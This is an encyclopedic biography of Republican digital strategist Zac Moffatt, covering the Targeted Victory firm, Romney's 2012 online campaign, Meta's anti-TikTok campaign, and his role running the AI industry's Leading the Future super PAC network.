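# Zac Moffatt: Republican digital strategist and co-leader of the Leading the Future super PAC

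## Career and the Targeted Victory consultancy

Zac Moffatt is an American political consultant who has spent much of his career urging Republican campaigns to move their money from television to the internet. He co-founded the digital firm Targeted Victory in 2009 and was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign in 2011 and 2012. Since December 2025 he has chaired the communications and advocacy division of Stagwell, the marketing company that owns Targeted Victory. He matters to AI policy because he has also run Leading the Future, a network of political committees, with the Democratic strategist Josh Vlasto since August 2025. The network spends the AI industry's money on elections to try to get one national AI law in place of many state ones. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reports that the network's backers include the venture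 capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and that former Targeted Victory employees are involved in several other parts of the industry's campaign.

Understanding Moffatt's work requires a few terms from American law. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Its uncoordinated spending for or against a candidate is called an independent expenditure. Campaigns and super PACs report their donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports, so an FEC filing is usually the best evidence of who hired a political consultant. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may campaign on issues and need not disclose its donors. Federal preemption is the constitutional rule that a national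 law overrides state laws on the same subject, and Leading the Future wants Congress to apply it to AI.

### Early posts

Moffatt rose through party organisation rather than technology. George Washington University's *Zac Moffatt*, the fullest of his biographies for these years, starts with his work at New York's City Hall as associate chief of staff to Michael Bloomberg, who had won the 2001 mayoral election as a Republican. He then worked on the 2004 Republican National Convention in New York and on the committee that staged George W. Bush's second inauguration in January 2005. He also worked on campaigns in New York, Oregon and Rhode Island, but the biography does not give the dates.

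The biography gives no dates for his next three jobs either, but the first was probably in 2006. He was "Victory director" of the Maryland Republican Party for Governor Robert Ehrlich and the Senate candidate Michael Steele, who both ran and lost that year. Victory is the Republicans' name for the joint programme of calls, door-knocking and turnout work that a state party runs for its whole ticket. He was also director of political education at the Republican National Committee, the party's national headquarters, and deputy director for statewide efforts at Freedom's Watch, a conservative 501(c)(4) active in 2007 and 2008. The biography seems to list the jobs in reverse order, which would put Maryland first and Freedom's Watch last. By the time he started his own business, he had worked for candidates, the party and an outside group that did not have to name its donors, and the business later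 had customers of all three kinds.

### What Targeted Victory sells

Personal Democracy Forum's *Zac Moffatt*, a speaker biography from the Romney campaign, names Michael Beach as his co-founder at Targeted Victory. By 2025, Stagwell was also describing Abe Adams and Ryan Meerstein as co-founders.

The firm began as an online advertising agency. A client brings a budget and a goal, such as reaching undecided voters in the suburbs of one state. The agency makes the advertisements, chooses the audiences and sites, buys the space, and moves the money around as results come in. For fundraising, it writes emails and text messages that ask for small donations, tries several versions on part of a contact list, and sends the most successful one to the rest. Data supports both advertising and fundraising, since a list is much more useful when the agency knows which people on it give, which ones vote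 and which ones delete the messages.

Stagwell (2022) explained in its annual report for 2021 that its agencies earn fees, commissions, and sometimes bonuses for good results. When one of them buys advertising, it mostly acts as the client's agent. The client's money passes through to the website or broadcaster, and the agency counts only the part it keeps as revenue. If a campaign pays an agency $1 million for online advertising at a hypothetical 10 percent commission, the campaign's FEC filing will show $1 million going to the agency, but the agency's revenue will be $100,000. Large sums beside a consultant's name in FEC data are therefore a poor guide to what the consultant made.

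Commissions also give consultants a stake in the choice of medium, because a consultant who keeps a share of the spending on television or the internet has a reason to recommend that medium. Much of Moffatt's public argument over the next decade was about the choice between the two.

### Clients, and the quarrel with television

The firm's best-known early client was Marco Rubio, who won a Senate seat in Florida in 2010. Sources usually credit the firm with more than 40 campaigns in that election cycle, a figure that presumably comes from the firm itself, as the later ones do. During the Romney campaign, Moffatt's biography listed more than 100 federal and national clients, including the Republican National Committee and FedEx. Targeted Victory (2017), in a press release that June, put the total at more than 700 campaigns and organisations, and by 2022 Advertising Week's *Zac Moffatt* put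 it at over 1,000. These are running totals from promotional material, and they count every client equally, whether it bought a whole presidential operation or one batch of emails. Moffatt has said that the firm had a staff of 20 when it joined Stagwell in 2017. Twenty people couldn't have fully run 700 campaigns, so many of those jobs were probably small.

After 2012, Targeted Victory's clients included the National Republican Senatorial Committee and the National Republican Congressional Committee, which work to elect Republicans to the Senate and the House, and American Crossroads, a super PAC that George W. Bush's chief strategist, Karl Rove, helped found. By June 2017, the firm was running digital marketing and fundraising for the Senate committee and for Paul Ryan, then Speaker of the House.

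Its own figures also suggest that it grew mostly as a fundraiser. In 2017 it claimed to have raised over $350 million for clients and managed more than $200 million in digital advertising. A later company profile, Built In's *Targeted Victory*, lists $1.45 billion in fundraising, roughly four times as much, and $330 million in advertising, about two thirds more. Stagwell told its shareholders that the firm raised $400 million for more than 100 political clients in 2024 alone, more than it had claimed for its first eight years combined.

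In public, though, Moffatt argued about advertising. In 2014, a few months before the midterm elections, he attacked what he called the "flat-earth society" of candidates and general consultants who cared only about television. He was speaking at the release of a survey called "Off the Grid", which Time covered. Republican pollster Neil Newhouse and Democratic pollster Julie Hootkin presented the results of 800 telephone interviews and two focus groups, held in Des Moines and Charlotte. Almost 30 percent of survey respondents had watched no live television except sports in the past week. Moffatt called such people off-the-grid voters and warned campaigns against "stubbornly believing that 1,000 gross rating points of broadcast will solve all issues."

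Campaigns buy television in gross rating points. A thousand points is enough airtime for the average person in a market to see an advertisement ten times. Moffatt argued that this average is misleading because heavy viewers may see the advertisement thirty times and off-the-grid voters never. That is a good argument for spending some of the money elsewhere, but a weaker one for leaving television, since about 70 percent of people in the same survey still watched it live. Google had paid for part of the survey and digital firms hosted the event, and Time pointed out that both had every interest in seeing the money move. The rivalry at the event was between digital consultants from both parties and the people who sell television.

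A year later, in AdExchanger's *Political Ad Dollars Are Calling, But For Some It's A Siren Song*, Moffatt again warned against relying too much on older media, citing House majority leader Eric Cantor's 2014 loss to a little-known challenger. One upset with many possible causes is weak evidence for that argument. Technology companies were then opening Washington offices to chase election money, and Moffatt predicted that some of those offices would end up deserted because all the campaigns combined were worth no more than one mid-sized car advertiser.

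According to the same article, conservative PACs outspent liberal ones by roughly $211 million in the 2012 election, while Barack Obama's campaign outspent Romney's by $207 million. Compared with Democrats, Republicans ran more of their money through super PACs and less through their candidate's campaign. This helps explain the kind of business Moffatt built, since a Republican consultant who wanted to grow had to be good at working for outside groups.

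Selling the same skills to companies offered Targeted Victory a way to grow beyond the political advertising market. After the 2016 elections, it hired Connie Partoyan as president to lead that effort, according to MediaPost's *Targeted Victory Names Partoyan President, Focuses On Global, Public Affairs*. She had run Direct Impact, a company with a national network of grassroots organisers, and said the aim was to combine traditional and digital tools to influence policy debates and improve corporate reputations. The firm's corporate clients have included FedEx, General Dynamics, IBM, Gillette and Facebook.

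### The sale to Stagwell

Stagwell began as a private equity fund under Mark Penn, a former pollster to Bill Clinton, and bought marketing agencies aligned with both parties. Accounts of when it acquired Targeted Victory differ by a year, but together they indicate that Stagwell bought a minority stake in 2017 or shortly before and took control in 2018. A Targeted Victory press release from June 2017 already described the firm as a member of the Stagwell group. Campaigns & Elections' *GOP Firm Targeted Victory Makes First Acquisition Following Investment from Stagwell*, from about 2022, says the original purchase was a minority stake taken five years earlier. MediaPost's *Stagwell Ups Moffatt To Oversee New Comms & Advocacy Division* dates the majority stake to 2018. None of these accounts gives a price for either purchase.

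The last step is much better documented, because Stagwell had by then merged with a listed company and had to publish its accounts. On October 1, 2021, it agreed to buy the remaining stake of about 27 percent in two equal parts, the first immediately and the second in July 2023, though the seller could delay the second until July 2025. Stagwell estimated the price at $73.9 million, but the final amount depended on the firm's financial results through 2025, which gave the seller a direct financial interest in its growth for four more years. The total could not exceed $135 million, and Stagwell could pay up to half in its own shares. The estimated price valued all of Targeted Victory at about $280 million, and the maximum valued it at about $500 million. Stagwell refers only to "the seller" in its accounts, so Moffatt's share of the money is unknown.

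In June 2022 the firm made its first acquisition under Stagwell, buying TMA Direct, a company that managed databases and sent marketing emails. TMA's accounts had to meet the standards of a public company before the deal could close. "There's nothing pleasant about it," Moffatt told Campaigns & Elections of the process. But he liked the timing, because campaigns were about to raise billions of dollars in the 180 days before the midterms and he expected the combined business to handle a large share of that money.

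### The Meta campaign against TikTok

Corporate work brought the firm its worst publicity. On March 30, 2022, Taylor Lorenz and Drew Harwell of the Washington Post, citing the firm's internal emails, reported that Facebook's parent company, Meta, was paying Targeted Victory for a nationwide campaign to turn the public against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app that was drawing away Facebook's younger users. According to the Associated Press summary in Fortune, *Meta paid a consulting firm to sling mud at TikTok* (2022), Targeted Victory had contracted with dozens of public relations firms around the country, which planted stories in local news and helped to place opinion pieces critical of TikTok. It was also trying to place letters and articles praising Facebook in local media. In an email reproduced in Mediaite's *CEO Shreds Washington Post Reporting on His Firm's Alleged Smear Campaign*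 (2022), a campaign director wrote, "Dream would be to get stories with headlines like 'From dances to danger'".

The Post reported that the firm had promoted stories about dangerous TikTok trends that had in fact started on Facebook. It had also circulated a local news report from Hawaii about a "slap a teacher" challenge on TikTok, though no such challenge existed there.

Meta confirmed that it had hired the firm. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that all platforms, including TikTok, should face "a level of scrutiny consistent with their growing ..." Moffatt said in a two-sentence statement that the firm's corporate practice managed bipartisan teams for its clients, and that its work for Meta was public knowledge and a source of pride. There is some support for the claim about public knowledge. The Free Speech Project's *Facebook hires GOP consulting firm in DC area to smear rival TikTok*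 (2022), a Georgetown University case file, cites a TechCrunch story about the hiring, although the story's headline describes Facebook as doing it "quietly". Moffatt had also met Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2016, according to a BBC report reprinted by Citi Newsroom. Facebook was then trying to calm conservatives who accused it of bias.

In a Twitter thread the same day, Moffatt went further and called key points of the story false. He objected to the implication that the people who signed letters to the editor had not written them or had not known about Meta. He said that they had, and that they would confirm it. The Independent took this to mean that the firm had been open about Meta's part in the letters it sent to editors. That goes beyond what Moffatt claimed in the thread, since the signers could have known about Meta's role without the newspapers' readers knowing.

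Moffatt rightly pointed out that the Post had itself reported some of the same rumoured trends, in certain cases more than six months earlier. "We emailed *their own* reporting!" he wrote. This shows that the firm had not made the stories up, but not that they were true, and he was also admitting that the firm had circulated them. TikTok objected to the circulation, saying that stoking coverage of trends not found on its platform could cause real harm. The technology journalist Casey Newton similarly objected that publicity for a fictitious challenge might inspire children to try it.

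Moffatt also mocked the Post for describing two letters to the editor as a "scorched earth campaign". In the thread as Mediaite reproduced it, he did not address the dozens of public relations firms, so the size of the operation remains in dispute, though its existence and purpose do not. He ended by saying that he was proud of the firm's work "to highlight the dangers of TikTok". He also complained that the Post had never answered his request to talk. Lorenz replied that she had sent the last email in the exchange and that it included her mobile number.

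Facebook had used outside firms for similar campaigns before. One public relations firm tried to plant stories against Google in 2011, and another, Definers, researched Facebook's critics in 2018. The episode provides the most detailed public view of Targeted Victory's corporate work, and the details are public only because someone gave reporters the emails. A company that pays for a campaign against a competitor doesn't have to report it to the FEC if no candidate is involved.

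### Tim Scott and the Stagwell post

Moffatt continued to work in politics after the publicity. Stagwell's *Zac Moffatt*, his current official biography, lists him as senior adviser to Tim Scott's 2023 presidential campaign. Scott, a South Carolina senator, entered the Republican race that May and left in November, before voting began. The biography does not describe Moffatt's work for the campaign.

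Two years later, on December 4, 2025, Stagwell put its communications and advocacy companies under a single head for the first time and made Moffatt their global chair. The group had more than 1,500 employees, and Stagwell expected it to bring in close to $400 million in net revenue that year (Stagwell, 2025). By Moffatt's figures, Targeted Victory had grown from 20 people to over 230, with annual revenue above $100 million. Axios' *Zac Moffatt to oversee Stagwell's communications and advocacy companies* (2025) reported that revenue in this part of Stagwell had been softening. Moffatt reports to Penn. Adams and Meerstein now lead Targeted Victory.

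The firms he oversees include SKDK, one of the best-known Democratic consultancies. Stagwell describes SKDK as left-of-center and Targeted Victory as right-of-center. The two work for opposite sides in elections, but in 2023 Stagwell put experts from both into one unit that advises companies on political risk. Stagwell said in its 2021 annual report that it handles such conflicts by keeping its agencies as separate, independent companies. Moffatt's role is somewhat at odds with that approach, since he told Axios that he would look for duplication across the group and that this might mean "some reshuffling to integrate expertise." He took the post four months after Leading the Future launched, and he has kept both jobs.

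## Running Mitt Romney's digital campaign, 2011 to 2012

Moffatt became digital director of Romney's exploratory committee on May 1, 2011, about a month before Romney formally entered the race. Most of the other Republican candidates had not yet hired in-house digital staff, according to ClickZ's *Mitt Romney Hires Digital Director*. Moffatt ran online advertising, email and online fundraising. He told ClickZ that consultants could not match the "dedication and integration" of a staff member, though he expected the campaign to use some, including Targeted Victory.

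Moffatt was senior staff, equal in rank to the communications and political directors. In *Movers & Shakers*, a 2012 interview with Campaigns & Elections, he called this the difference between Romney's campaign and John McCain's in 2008. His department stayed small during the primaries. It grew from 14 people in April 2012 to 160 by November, according to a source in Roll Call's *In Private Meeting, RNC, GOP Digital Strategists Look to Improve* (2012). His Stagwell biography says he had a staff of 150 and a budget of more than $100 million. *Prototype Politics* (2016), by the communication scholar Daniel Kreiss, identifies only 87 people who did technology, digital or data work for Romney, against 342 for Obama. Kreiss and his students worked from campaign finance records and LinkedIn profiles, so they probably missed people on both sides.

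### The survey behind the strategy

Moffatt's case for moving money online rested on a September 2011 telephone survey, which Targeted Victory sponsored with Chong & Koster, a Democratic digital consultancy, and SAY Media, an online advertising company. Neil Newhouse, who also worked on the 2014 survey, and the Democratic pollster Thomas Eldon polled 800 likely voters nationally and another 300 across Ohio and Florida. According to SAY Media's *Changing Media Landscape Makes it Harder to Reach Voters*, 31 percent of the national sample and 38 percent of the Ohio sample had watched no live television in the past week. If the extra 300 interviews were split evenly, each state had only 150 and a margin of error of about eight points, so Ohio may not have differed from the country as a whole.

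The national figure is sound for the question the pollsters asked, but Moffatt overstated what it meant. In Frank Koughan's *The Digital Campaign*, a PBS documentary made shortly before the election, Moffatt said one in three voters "do not see a TV spot." Someone who watches no live television in one week of September may still watch some during a months-long campaign.

His partner Michael Beach said in 2012, in Campaigns & Elections' *Targeting the unreachable voter online*, that the share of likely voters not watching live television had risen since the survey. The same sponsors repeated the survey that year and got 29 percent, which SAY Media considered statistically flat, according to ClickZ's *Nearly a Third of Likely Voters Ignore Live TV*. The 2014 survey, which made an exception for sports, also found almost 30 percent. So live television missed a large group of voters, but these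 surveys show no sign that the group was growing. All three sponsors stood to gain from the finding. SAY Media and Targeted Victory later became partners in aiming video advertisements at people who didn't watch live television.

Moffatt had an easy time making the argument inside the campaign. He said that Beth Myers, one of Romney's senior advisers, and her team watched recordings, Netflix and Hulu themselves, and that they would have been much harder to persuade if they hadn't.

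### Buying audiences instead of sites

To reach these voters, Moffatt used a data management platform, a central store of data about people that lets a campaign choose who sees its online advertisements, whatever site they visit. Campaigns had often kept separate lists for mail, telephone calls, volunteers and online work. Moffatt combined the data and based all of the campaign's online targeting on it.

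The process starts with the voter file, the official list of registered voters. Data companies add commercial information, such as magazine subscriptions and the cars people own. One of them, Aristotle, supplied both presidential campaigns and held up to 500 facts about a person. The campaign then predicts how people will vote and sorts them into "buckets". It asks its supporters to volunteer, donate and vote, tries to persuade the undecided, and spends nothing on people committed to the other candidate.

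A campaign then has to find the same people online. Advertisers and websites place cookies, small pieces of code that track browsing, on people's computers. By matching cookies with voter data, a campaign can recognise a browser that probably belongs to an undecided man in Virginia. Moffatt sent his target lists to Targeted Victory, where Beach's team narrowed the audience by state, device type, and then traits such as age and sex. The firm bought advertising space on the sites those browsers visited. "I'm looking for the audience; I'm not looking for a site," Moffatt told Campaigns & Elections. The campaign also learned whether people shared an advertisement or watched more videos after it, which helped it decide what to show next.

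Beach warned that narrowing the audience too much produces a very well targeted advertisement that only eight people see, when the candidate needs a million votes.

Targeted Victory stored its data with the advertising technology company Lotame. In 2012 it also made an exclusive deal with Pulpo Media, which specialised in reaching Hispanic internet users. According to ClickZ's *Romney Ad Firm Partners for Big Data on Hispanics*, the two firms could pick out, for example, Hispanic mothers in Miami who voted independent. Targeted Victory could also use the resulting groups, which the Romney campaign had helped it build, for its other political clients.

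Independent tracking suggests that Moffatt did buy advertising this way. The analytics firm Moat found that about 82 percent of Romney's display advertising in the last two months ran through Google's AdSense network and Lotame. AdExchanger's *Obama Buys More Display Ads Than Romney, And In More Places* reported that Obama spread his more widely and bought some space directly from sites such as the New York Times, which Moffatt had called "part of the vanity campaign."

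Moffatt was less convincing when he said that 2012 was the first election in which online advertising persuaded and mobilised voters. Most of Obama's online advertising budget in 2008 had already gone to persuasion, according to *A Research Agenda for Online Political Advertising*, a draft by Lisa Barnard and Kreiss that drew on interviews with the staff who ran that advertising. In June 2012, ClickZ judged in *Digital Ad Spend Gap Widens Between Obama and Romney* that both campaigns were using most of their online advertising to collect contact details and donations, and that Obama seemed to be trying persuasion more often than Romney. ClickZ added that Romney might have been spending on video, which was harder to track.

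The same draft cites a survey in which 86 percent of the public did not want targeted political advertising. Moffatt answered such worries by saying that the campaign put people in broad groups and did not need to know exactly who was watching.

### The engagement example

Obama had about ten times as many Facebook followers as Romney. Moffatt dismissed follower counts as "vanity metrics" and preferred to count engagement, meaning actions such as commenting on or sharing a post. His usual example was June 28, 2012, when the Supreme Court upheld Obama's health care law. By his count, Romney had 494,000 engagements on the subject from 2.6 million followers, and Obama had 464,000 from 27.4 million.

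Moffatt gave the rates as 23 percent for Romney and 1.7 percent for Obama. Dividing his own numbers gives the same rate for Obama but 19 percent for Romney. He may have used follower counts from different dates, since 494,000 is 23 percent of about 2.1 million. The Washington Examiner's *How Mitt Romney Does Digital* (2012) reported that by August he was saying 27 percent for the same day. Even at 19 percent, Romney's rate was 11 times Obama's.

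Most of that difference comes from the size of the two follower lists, since Romney had only 30,000 more engagements than Obama, or about 6 percent. Obama had been collecting followers since his first presidential campaign, and many of them had probably stopped paying attention. Moffatt had also chosen a day on which Romney's supporters had just lost a major court case and had good reason to be angry. Engagements count actions, so one person who comments three times may count as three, and that person may be an opponent who came to argue.

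The example shows that Romney's smaller following could produce as much activity as Obama's on a big day, which is useful for raising money and spreading a message, but not that the activity won any votes. Testing that would require showing the campaign's messages to a random group of voters and comparing their turnout or choices with those of similar voters who had not seen them. Barnard and Kreiss's draft cites one study that found political messages on sites like Facebook did not increase participation compared with traditional media, and another that found Facebook advertisements "liked" by a person's friends had no effect on voting patterns.

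### Twenty-two people to approve a tweet

The best account of how the department worked is in *Seizing the moment* (Kreiss, 2014), a study of how the two campaigns used Twitter. Kreiss interviewed two senior members of Obama's staff and four members of Romney's digital team, including Moffatt and his deputy, Abe Adams. Each interview lasted more than an hour, and some lasted more than six. He also compared their accounts with the campaigns' tweets around the conventions and debates.

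Moffatt was on the senior staff but did not control what his department published. Caitlin Checkett, the digital integration director, said that every tweet, Facebook post, blog post and photograph needed approval, and that by the end 22 people had to agree. Moffatt joked that the campaign had "the best tweets ever written by 17 people." His staff often reused press releases because those had already been approved.

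Obama's digital team worked within the campaign's general message but could publish without this process. At the Republican convention, Clint Eastwood spoke to an empty chair, pretending Obama was sitting in it. The team replied that evening with a photograph of the president in his own chair and the words "This Seat's Taken". Almost 60,000 people retweeted it. Romney's account did not mention Eastwood that evening.

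For the first presidential debate, Romney's team avoided the delay by getting approvals in advance. About a month before, the digital and communications staff began rehearsing on Saturdays. They prepared more than 200 graphics and a 90-page research document, predicted what Obama would say, and matched a response to each point. On the night of the debate, they sat in one room and chose from this material, though the communications staff still made the final decisions. Rebecca Heisler, who ran social media, said the campaign's most successful fundraising tweet was a request for $15 sent right after the debate.

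Moffatt thought the social media reaction to the first debate was so overwhelming that Obama's aides could not claim afterwards that their candidate had done well. Obama's digital director, Teddy Goff, partly agreed. He said reporters were treating Twitter as a measure of public opinion, and that a BuzzFeed journalist had declared Romney the winner after 40 minutes. But Goff also admitted that Obama had debated badly, and the study cannot separate the effect of the tweets from that of the debate itself. Obama's team took the method seriously enough to draft hundreds of tweets before the second debate.

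The complaints about approval come from people who had lost an election and had reason to blame other departments. Still, several of them described the same problem, and Kreiss found their accounts consistent with what the campaign had posted. In a later article for The Monkey Cage, he regretted the attention this part of his study had received. He was more struck by the similarity between the two campaigns, which both used Twitter mainly to influence journalists. Goff also shared Moffatt's preference for engagement over follower counts.

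### What the $67 million bought

Three weeks after the election, The Washington Times (2012) reported that Targeted Victory had received $67 million and that campaign filings listed only $1 million of it as payment for advertising. This made it look as though the digital director's own firm had collected a large sum in consulting fees.

Moffatt told HuffPost that about 88 percent of the money Romney's campaign had paid the firm for "digital consulting" was spent on advertisements. If the other $66 million all carried that label, about $58 million of it bought advertisements and $8 million paid for everything else, including the firm's own fees. This calculation is rough because the campaign also filed online advertising under direct mail consulting and four other headings, according to MediaPost's *Obama Beats Romney In Online Political Ad Spend*. Neither Moffatt nor the campaign published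 invoices that would confirm the 88 percent figure, but it is plausible for an agency that buys advertising with its clients' money.

The labels also distorted comparisons with Obama. The most dramatic comparison was in PBS NewsHour's *Obama spent 10 times as much on social media as Romney*, where a guest put Romney's entire digital spending at $4.7 million. ClickZ had already found $7.6 million by the end of May. The gap narrowed when ClickZ's *Obama Group Slams Romney in Web Ads* included the party committees and the funds that each candidate shared with his party. *Agenda for Online Political Advertising* (Barnard and Kreiss, 2013) used a press estimate that Obama spent twice as much as Romney. HuffPost went through the final reports of all these committees and adjusted the totals using Moffatt's 88 percent.

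| Source | What it counted | Obama's side | Romney's side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClickZ | Campaigns, through May 2012 | $26.9 million | $7.6 million | 3.5 to 1 |
| ClickZ | Campaigns, parties and joint funds, through July 2012 | $39.7 million | $17.4 million | 2.3 to 1 |
| PBS NewsHour | Campaigns, dates not given | $47 million | $4.7 million | 10 to 1 |
| Barnard and Kreiss | Campaigns, 2012 election | $52 million | $26 million | 2 to 1 |
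| HuffPost | Campaigns, parties and joint funds, from January 2011 to the final reports | $118.1 million | $100.6 million | 1.2 to 1 |

Obama spent more online, and his lead was large until the summer, but over the whole election it was probably far smaller than ten to one. Moat found that Obama ran ten times as many display advertisements as Romney in the last two months. That finding supports a wider gap and doesn't depend on labels, but it left out video and counted advertisements instead of measuring their cost. HuffPost's total for the Republican side is close to the budget of more than $100 million in Moffatt's biographies, so the biographies may include the party's money as well as the campaign's.

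It is unclear whether Moffatt personally profited from these payments. The filings do not settle the matter, because campaigns have to report which companies they pay but not who owns them. When he joined the campaign, ClickZ called him both "a partner" and "formerly a partner" in Targeted Victory in the same article. The Washington Times described the firm as "led by" him, and the firm did not answer the newspaper's questions. By December 11, 2012, five weeks after the election, he was writing on the firm's blog. He may have kept his shares throughout, or given up a position and later returned to it.

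Either way, he was sending work to a firm he had co-founded and soon rejoined, and conservatives were angry about such arrangements. Drew Ryun, a former Republican National Committee official, told the Washington Times that Republican consultants had "a very incestuous relationship" and sent money to companies they controlled. The newspaper's main examples were two other vendors, which had billed $84 million for direct mail and telemarketing. The blogger Erick Erickson pointed to one floor of an office building in Alexandria, Virginia. Common Dreams (2012) reported that it housed Targeted Victory, the pro-Romney super PAC Restore Our Future, and the company that bought advertising for Karl Rove's groups. The shared floor helps explain why people suspected the super PAC of coordinating its spending with the campaign, but it does not prove that this happened.

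Obama's campaign also relied on an outside firm for online advertising. Bully Pulpit Interactive, founded by veterans of his 2008 campaign, bought $79 million worth of ads and took a commission.

### Project Orca and Moffatt's defence

Project Orca, the most famous technical failure of Romney's campaign, was probably not Moffatt's responsibility. The computer system was meant to track which supporters had voted on election day, so that the campaign could urge the rest to vote. It crashed, and many volunteers went home. Critics often blamed the digital operation, but unnamed officials said that Orca belonged to the political department under Rich Beeson, according to the Washington Times. The newspaper found no payments to consultants for the project in the campaign's filings.

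Moffatt began defending his part of the campaign a month after the defeat. On December 6, he helped lead a private review for several dozen Republican digital strategists. One attendee told Roll Call that Moffatt repeatedly said his team had faced a huge job with very little time. Obama had been preparing for years, while Romney had to get through a primary first.

Five days later, Moffatt (2012) wrote in a blog post, *Successes of the Romney and Republican Digital Efforts in 2012*, that the campaign had given the Republican National Committee contact details for more than a million online donors, who had contributed over $100 million that year, and 2.2 million other new email addresses. He wrote that the campaign had built this list in just over five months, and that it would have raised at least $15 million more on the day of the health care ruling if it had had the list then.

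Moffatt had been in the job for 18 months, though, and ClickZ had reported in 2011 that Romney's committee was already putting its digital money into infrastructure. The five months cover only the period after Romney had effectively won the nomination. The $15 million is also a guess about something that never happened. But Moffatt was right that Romney started from a weaker position. Kreiss found that between 2004 and 2012, Democratic presidential campaigns hired 507 people for technology and data work, and Republican campaigns hired 123. Eleven members of Obama's 2008 team had stayed together through the 2010 elections and then joined his re-election campaign, while Moffatt had no comparable team to inherit.

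The party acknowledged in its own review that Democrats had "the clear edge on new media and ground game." Some academics doubted that Obama's celebrated operation had made much difference. Aaron Strauss later found, in *The Obama campaign won GOTV gold in the 2012 campaign games*, that Obama's operation had been better than Romney's at getting people to vote. Strauss had worked for the Democrats in 2012, and he measured the turnout effort, most of which was outside Moffatt's department. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of Moffatt's advertising, so its effect on the vote is unknown.

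## How Leading the Future was set up and what Moffatt argues

Thirteen years after the Romney campaign, Moffatt took charge of another large advertising budget, for the AI industry. Before Leading the Future was formed, Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, held talks with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*, a topic page that takes its text from Wikipedia. The network launched publicly on August 25, 2025, and SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) covered it that evening.

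The launch release, reprinted in full in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), put the initial commitments at more than $100 million. The named supporters were Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. OpenAI was not on the list. Brockman has said he gave in a personal capacity, and OpenAI later wrote that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI", according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lehane's part in the early talks weakens the claim that OpenAI was separate from the group, though what he discussed with McCune is not public.

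The donors put one operative from each party in charge. Vlasto had been press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. Nobody seems to have explained publicly how the donors chose Moffatt. According to the release, Targeted Victory had worked for more than half of the current Republican leadership in Congress, which would be a sufficient reason to choose him.

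### The Fairshake model

Vlasto was also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the new network copied its method. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving generously to friendly candidates in both parties. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, reports that in 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary, and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and crypto sceptic.

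Both candidates might have lost anyway. But the method relies as much on scaring legislators as on defeating candidates. A legislator who has watched a colleague lose after $10 million in attack ads may drop a bill before anyone spends money against her.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the rival network Public First, doubted that this would work for AI. He told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that AI is a general-purpose technology "that everyone has a view on", so the industry could not count on a complacent public. Few voters had strong opinions about crypto regulation, which made it easier for politicians to give way to the industry.

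Transformer reported that several people from Targeted Victory worked on the crypto campaign, the AI campaign or both. Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, used to be the firm's vice president of public affairs. Company filings list Jill Barclay, a former managing director of the firm, as the nonprofit's president. She was also treasurer of America Forward Now, which funded a group that attacked politicians it saw as hostile to crypto. Josh Arnold, another former executive, joined Andreessen Horowitz in 2025 and registered to lobby on AI. Logan Dobson was a vice president at Targeted Victory while he ran Stand With Crypto, which scored candidates on their support for the industry.

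Those jobs are on record, but nothing on record shows that Moffatt directs them as a single operation. He and Leamer presumably plan together, since Build American AI is openly an affiliate of Leading the Future. There is no published evidence that he directs Arnold or Dobson, and their jobs may only reflect that political consultants often go to work for people they already know. The methods did carry over, however. The launch release promised "legislative scorecard production", and Build American AI asks candidates for their positions on AI policy in a questionnaire.

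### Where a donor's dollar goes

Leading the Future collects most of the money and leaves most of the spending to its affiliates.

| Organisation | Legal form | What it does | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Federal super PAC | Raises money and funds the others | Donors and transfers, in FEC filings |
| Think Big | Federal super PAC | Advertises in Democratic races | Donors, advertising costs and direct payees, in FEC filings |
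| American Mission | Federal super PAC | Advertises in Republican races | The same as for Think Big |
| American Mission Florida | State political committee | Supports Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor | Contributions and payments, in Florida's filings |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Advertises for a national AI law | Yearly totals, but no donors' names |

Suppose Marc Andreessen gives a dollar to Leading the Future. The super PAC reports his name to the FEC and passes the dollar to Think Big, and both committees report the transfer. Think Big then buys an advertisement for a Democrat and reports it as an independent expenditure, naming the candidate.

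*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports from the filings that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by November 2026, including $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission. Separate super PACs let the same donors appeal to opposite electorates. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

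The money cannot be traced past the companies that the super PACs pay. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a nonprofit that monitors campaign finance, filed a complaint with the FEC about two of these companies, Lantern Production Consultants and Summit Ridge Media Group. Think Big had paid 97 percent of its money to Lantern, and American Mission had paid about 95 percent of its money to Summit Ridge. Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025. Both used mail centres in Nevada as addresses, and neither had a website or any known client outside the network. Together they had received more than $10.5 million for work ranging from polling to television advertising.

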